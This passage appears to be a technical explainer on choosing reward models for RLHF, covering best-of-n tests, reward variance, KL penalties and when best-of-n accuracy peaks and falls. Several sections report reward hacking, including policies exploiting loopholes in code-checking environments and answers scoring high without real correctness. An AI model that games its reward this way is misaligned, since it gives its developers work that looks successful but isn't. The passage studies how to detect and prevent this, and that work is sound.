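A reward model may also become unreliable when the policy's answers differ from the ones the reward model was trained on. If this is the cause, the proxy reward should keep rising during a run while task scores stall or fall, and this effect should be worst for reward models trained without any answers like the policy's.

The Skywork-only pair fits this prediction, but the three Llama-based reward models don't. All three were trained on the Tulu preferences, which include answers from the policy's own starting point, yet they did worse in PPO than the two that weren't. Perhaps the result depends on how familiar the text was to the base model before any preference training. That explanation is harder to rule out, and nobody has tested it in these runs.

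Razin and colleagues tested the narrower version. Their five trained reward models all started from the policy's own supervised checkpoint, and those trained on fewer of the policy's answers evaluated its answers less accurately. The researchers report that reward models with low accuracy on the policy's answers trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. So sharing a base model with the policy isn't enough, because unfamiliar answers can still cause these problems.

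In the runs with public reward models, the two Llama-based models were more accurate than the two Gemma-based ones, and their lead was slightly larger on answers from Llama policies. The lead averaged 4.5 percentage points on answers from the Pythia policies and 5.4 points on answers from the Llama policies. ArmoRM's own Llama ancestry may have contributed to the 0.9-point difference.

### Low variance for a foreign policy

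If the Llama-based reward models gave this policy's answers nearly equal scores, that would explain why the models did well under best-of-n and poorly in PPO. In that case, a weaker KL penalty should have helped.

The rerun is only weak evidence against this explanation because the change was so small. Measuring the spread of each reward model's scores over the 16 stored answers would largely settle the question.

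The measurements don't support a general rule across families. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance of the four public reward models for all six policies, and GRM-Gemma-2-2B had the lowest for all six. Neither is related to any of the policies tested. The policy's training mattered more, with variance ranging from 0.40 to 0.64 for the four SFT policies and from 0.25 to 0.34 for the two Instruct policies.

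### Different preference data

Malik and colleagues attribute the poorer results of the Skywork-only reward models to their training prompts, which differ from the ones PPO used. If they are right, adding the Tulu preferences should close the gap. Model 17 reached 58.5, while model 2, which has the same base and learning rate but was trained on both datasets, reached 60.4.

That comparison changes more than the prompts, because the Tulu data also has different answers, a different judge (GPT-4o) and more than three times as many pairs. Any of these could account for the two-point difference. The two datasets also produce reward models with different strengths. On Tulu 3 8B SFT, the best reward model trained only on Skywork data scored 93.7 on the benchmark's focus domain and 62.9 on factuality, while the best one trained only on Tulu data scored 71.3 and 74.3. Of the benchmark's domains,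 factuality best predicted best-of-n results, so the Skywork-only models' low best-of-n scores may simply reflect weaker judgment of facts.

Preference data can also introduce biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examines whether four reward models trained on Skywork data rely on features such as length, structure, jargon and flattery. It finds that these features are unevenly distributed between preferred and rejected answers in the data, and suggests that reward models often exaggerate the imbalance. A policy trained with PPO could then learn to produce more of these features.

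Different prompts can't explain the losses of the three Llama-based reward models, since all three learned from the Tulu data, two of them with Skywork added. These losses were the larger ones, and their cause is unknown. A first step toward separating the possible explanations would be to plot the proxy reward against the task scores at each checkpoint of the existing runs. If the proxy reward rose while the task scores stayed flat, that would suggest errors in the reward model. If the proxy reward barely moved, that would suggest low variance or too strong a penalty.

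## How can a best-of-n test be made to say more about training?

A developer who has stored a policy's answers and their scores can use them to learn more than which reward model wins at n = 16. The table lists five changes to the usual test. Nobody appears to have checked all five together against training results, so the right-hand column gives the support for each one separately.

| Change to the test | Support so far |
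|---|---|
| 1. Sample from the policy that will go into training, on its training prompts | Theory, and experiments with small policies |
| 2. Check that the answers to each prompt vary in quality | Experience from RewardBench 2 |
| 3. Raise n in steps and look for a peak | Good evidence for best-of-n, only theory for training |
| 4. Measure reward variance on the policy's answers | Experiments, which link it to speed more than to quality |
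| 5. Repeat the test on a checkpoint from a short training run | Theory and indirect evidence |

### Choosing the answers

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin and colleagues criticize benchmarks that give a single ranking of reward models for all language models. In their experiments, the best of four public reward models depended on which language model was being trained. A best-of-n test on a different language model's answers can therefore favor the wrong reward model.

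Sampling from the policy that will be trained isn't enough, though. Malik and colleagues sampled from the same Tulu 3 8B SFT that they later trained, and best-of-16 still ranked the Llama-based reward models highest. Their best-of-n prompts came from evaluation sets, while PPO used prompts from the Tulu preference mixture. Nobody has checked whether best-of-n on the training prompts would have predicted the PPO results better. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* gives some reason to try, since it found that accuracy on training-like prompts was the better predictor. Most training prompts have no answer key, however. A learned judge can score the responses instead, but it may share the flaws of the reward models under test.

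The answers must also vary in quality. Malik and colleagues rejected stronger generators, including the Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. These gave too many right answers, and the reward models' results on different tasks stopped correlating with one another, although they had correlated with the weaker Tulu 3 8B SFT. This suggests that the remaining differences between reward models are mostly noise.

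This creates a conflict when the policy the developer wants to train is already strong. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with GRPO. Before training, a single answer was right 72.2% of the time on 500 test problems, and at least one of four was right on 85.2% of problems. Even a perfect reward model choosing among four answers would therefore gain only 13 points over a random choice. If every problem had been equally hard, at least one of four answers would have been right 99.4% of the time. The policy evidently solves some problems almost always and others almost never, so taking more samples helps less than one might expect.

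Switching to a weaker generator restores variety in the answers, but the reward models then score answers that the trained policy may never write. A better compromise is probably to keep the policy and use only prompts on which, say, 2 to 14 of its 16 answers are right. This suggestion follows from the arithmetic, but no one has tested whether it improves predictions of training outcomes.

A reward model that looks reliable on mixed prompts may be less reliable on the hardest ones, so filtering prompts by difficulty changes what a best-of-n test measures. Agnihotri and Kapoor also trained on the 1,758 problems that their starting policy mostly failed. Their reward, an estimated probability that an answer is correct, averaged 0.28 on these problems, although only 17% of answers were right. The gain on the test problems was 1.9 points, compared with 4.65 when they trained on the wider set.

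The prompts the filter removes still matter in training. If all 16 answers are right, the reward model will usually score some of them higher than others, and reinforcement learning will push the policy toward whatever distinguishes the higher-scoring ones. The developer should keep these prompts for the variance check.

### Looking for a peak

A peak at small n is a warning about the reward model. Yu and colleagues, for example, saw accuracy fall before n = 512. Finding no peak is weaker evidence that the model is safe. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a third possibility, in which the true reward falls from the first extra sample. Declines in those experiments were more pronounced when the reward model was trained on noisy labels or less data.

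In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) explain these patterns for problems whose answers are either right or wrong. Best-of-n returns a right answer if the highest-scoring right answer scores higher than the highest-scoring wrong one.

Let p be the probability that a sampled answer is right and q the probability that a right answer outscores a wrong one. Best-of-2 is right if both answers are right, or if one is right and gets the higher score, which gives

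accuracy at n = 2: p² + 2p(1 − p)q

This is greater than p exactly when q is above 1/2, so ordinary pairwise accuracy decides whether the curve first goes up or down.

As n grows, the average scores matter less. The sample contains about np right answers and n(1 − p) wrong ones, and only the highest score in each group matters. If a group's scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest of m scores is roughly μ + σ · √(2 log m). For large enough n, the group with the larger σ therefore has the highest score, however much lower its mean is. Combining the two conditions gives four phases.

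| Does a right answer usually outscore a wrong one? | Group with the longer upper tail | Accuracy as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Right answers | Rises steadily |
| No | Right answers | Falls, then recovers |
| Yes | Wrong answers | Rises, then falls |
| No | Wrong answers | Falls steadily |

For the curve that rises and then falls, setting the two expected maximums equal gives the n at which wrong answers catch up:

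n* = exp( (μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²) )

Yano and colleagues report the means and variances of six reward models' scores on Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to GSM8K problems. With these values, the formula gives an n* of about 20 for RAMO and for the reward model that Malik and colleagues trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on both preference datasets. It gives roughly 100 for Skywork's Qwen3-8B reward model and more than ten billion for Skywork's Llama-3.1-8B reward model.

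These estimates are very rough. The exponential magnifies small errors in the inputs, and the published variances may include differences between problems, which don't affect best-of-n. For the first two models, the wrong answers' scores also have a longer lower tail than upper tail, so a normal distribution overstates how often wrong answers get very high scores. The real turning points are probably later.

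A rising average can hide prompts on which accuracy falls. With Malik and colleagues' reward model, accuracy over the whole dataset rose from 31.5% at n = 32 to 34.3% at n = 8,192, but it fell from 19.0% to 5.7% on the problems that Yano and colleagues classify as reward hacking. A developer should therefore count the prompts on which accuracy declines as well as plot the average.

Yano and colleagues also propose a stopping criterion that needs only reward scores. It fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores for one prompt and treats the group with the higher mean as the right answers. If the other group has the larger variance, it estimates n* and stops sampling at that value, but never before 32 samples. On the reward-hacking problems above, this raised accuracy at n = 8,192 from 5.7% to 11.6%. Over the whole dataset, it used 32% fewer samples and accuracy hardly changed.

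The criterion's main assumption usually held. Wrong answers had the higher average score on 11% of problems, and on only 1.4% did they also have the smaller variance, a combination that would make early stopping harmful. On 71% of problems, the right answers had the higher average and the wrong ones had the larger variance. By the normal-distribution argument, accuracy on all of these problems would eventually fall as n grows, so n* would exist for each of them and only its size is informative.

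One can turn n* into a rough warning for training. Tilting a policy multiplies the total probability of a normally distributed group by exp(βμ + β²σ²/2). The odds of a right answer therefore improve at first and return to their starting value when

β = 2(μ_right − μ_wrong) / (σ_wrong² − σ_right²)

If right and wrong answers are about equally common, the tilted policy's KL from the starting policy is then close to log n*. An n* of 20 would mean trouble at around 3 nats, and a training run may well go past that. This estimate may be too low, because reinforcement learning used more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gains in Gao and colleagues' experiments. It also assumes normal tails, and no one has tested it against real runs.

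### Measuring the spread of scores

Reward variance is the spread of a reward model's scores over one policy's answers to a prompt, and measuring it requires no new samples. It predicts the reward model's own score better than it predicts the gold reward, so a developer should read it together with best-of-n accuracy.

The first compares the spread of the scores with the KL penalty. Best-of-16 picks the same answer whether its lead is large or small, but the size of the lead matters in training. The developer weights each of the 16 stored answers by exp(score/λ), where λ is the penalty coefficient planned for training. With λ = 0.05, an answer that scores 0.01 higher than another gets only 1.22 times the weight, while a lead of one point gives it practically all the weight. If the weights are nearly equal, the penalty will keep the policy almost unchanged. If one answer takes nearly all the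 weight, the penalty will do little to restrain the policy, and errors in the size of the scores become dangerous.

This is the softened best-of-n that Aminian and colleagues studied, with β set to 1/λ, but it hasn't been tested as a forecast. It suits PPO and RLOO better than standard GRPO, which divides out the spread of rewards within each group. Agnihotri and Kapoor use a version of GRPO that only subtracts the group's mean, so the size of reward differences still affects the updates.

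The second comparison sets the score gap between right and wrong answers against the score gaps among right answers. RewardBench 2 does this in its ties domain, which Malik and colleagues included because the training signal toward correctness should be stronger than the signal to prefer one right answer over another. A developer can make the same comparison on the policy's own answers. High variance in the scores would be a bad sign if most of it came from differences among right answers.

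### Testing again after some training

All of these checks use the starting policy, but the policy soon changes during training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why this matters even with unlimited preference data. A reward model that can't represent human preferences exactly must make some errors, and training it on the starting policy's answers makes the errors smallest on those answers. As the policy's answers change, the same reward model is no longer the best available fit for them.

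*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) provides indirect evidence that the shift does harm. Its method, DIAL, keeps adapting the reward model to the current policy's answers during PPO, which sped up training and improved the true reward on a separate evaluation set. But the experiment doesn't show that a second best-of-n test would have identified which reward models needed adapting.

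Evidence also suggests that the starting policy's behavior alone predicts training outcomes poorly. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models to write code in environments with known loopholes and recorded when at least half of the answers exploited one. Policies that used a loophole more often at the start did not always reach that point sooner. A simulator fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model predicted the outcome for eight training recipes with a 4-billion-parameter model, with a median error of 11.3% and a rank correlation of 0.85 with the observed order.

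The simulator made better predictions than five real runs of each target recipe, which predicted five other runs with a median error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67. One short run may therefore be a noisy guide. The loopholes were in the code-checking environment, and it is not known whether the same approach would work for errors in a learned reward model.

For the second test, the developer trains the policy briefly against each remaining candidate, samples new answers from each checkpoint and checks whether that candidate still ranks them correctly. A tenth of a RewardBench 2 run would take about 77 GPU-hours, so training against five candidates would take half the compute of one full run. Sharing a single checkpoint would take less compute, but the other candidates would then be tested on answers from a policy trained against a different reward model.

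Checking whether accuracy on the new answers has dropped since the first test is more useful than ranking the candidates by the checkpoint's task score, because an early lead can disappear later in training. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends looking for answers with unusually high rewards but weak independent validation, and tracking how the score distribution changes.

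Agnihotri and Kapoor provide a good model for such a check. In every training run, they logged whether each answer was correct, but they gave correctness no weight in the reward except in the run that trained on the answer key. Across 25,600 answers, they saw no sign of reward hacking. They also trained on random rewards, which added only 0.65 points, and on the answer key, which did about as well as their own reward. These controls show how much of a gain comes from the reward. But the runs lasted only 100 steps, and the researchers work for the company that built the reward.

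### Recipes and checkpoints

Even without these changes, best-of-n is good for rejecting bad reward models, and it rejected the two worst in RewardBench 2. Training starts from the policy's ordinary answers, so a reward model that ranks those badly will give bad updates from the first batch. A good best-of-n result is evidence only about the first updates.

Malik and colleagues advise developers choosing among the remaining candidates to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of using the finished checkpoint. In their runs, training the reward model with the best recipe from the policy's own starting point, rather than from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, raised the PPO score by about five points.

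Some parts of the recipe worked for every base model tested. Combining both preference datasets gave a higher average benchmark score than either one alone, and training on only part of the data lowered scores. Two epochs sometimes did better than the usual one, but a third rarely helped much.

The nine matched reward models led to nearly equal PPO scores despite their different recipes, so the evidence for using one's own base model is much stronger than that for copying the best recipe. A developer with a decent matched reward model may gain little from improving its recipe, at least in a set-up like this one.

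Nathan Lambert, a member of the RewardBench 2 team, told VentureBeat that companies doing their own reinforcement learning should adopt the practices and datasets behind leading reward models. He said companies that only want to rerank answers or filter data can choose the model that scores best in their domain.

Reranking avoids the lineage problem because it doesn't change the policy, and the reward model can use a different tokenizer because it reads finished text. A developer could rerank a Tulu model's math answers with a reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. The best such reward model scored 71.6 on the benchmark's math domain, higher than Malik and colleagues' own 70-billion-parameter reward models.
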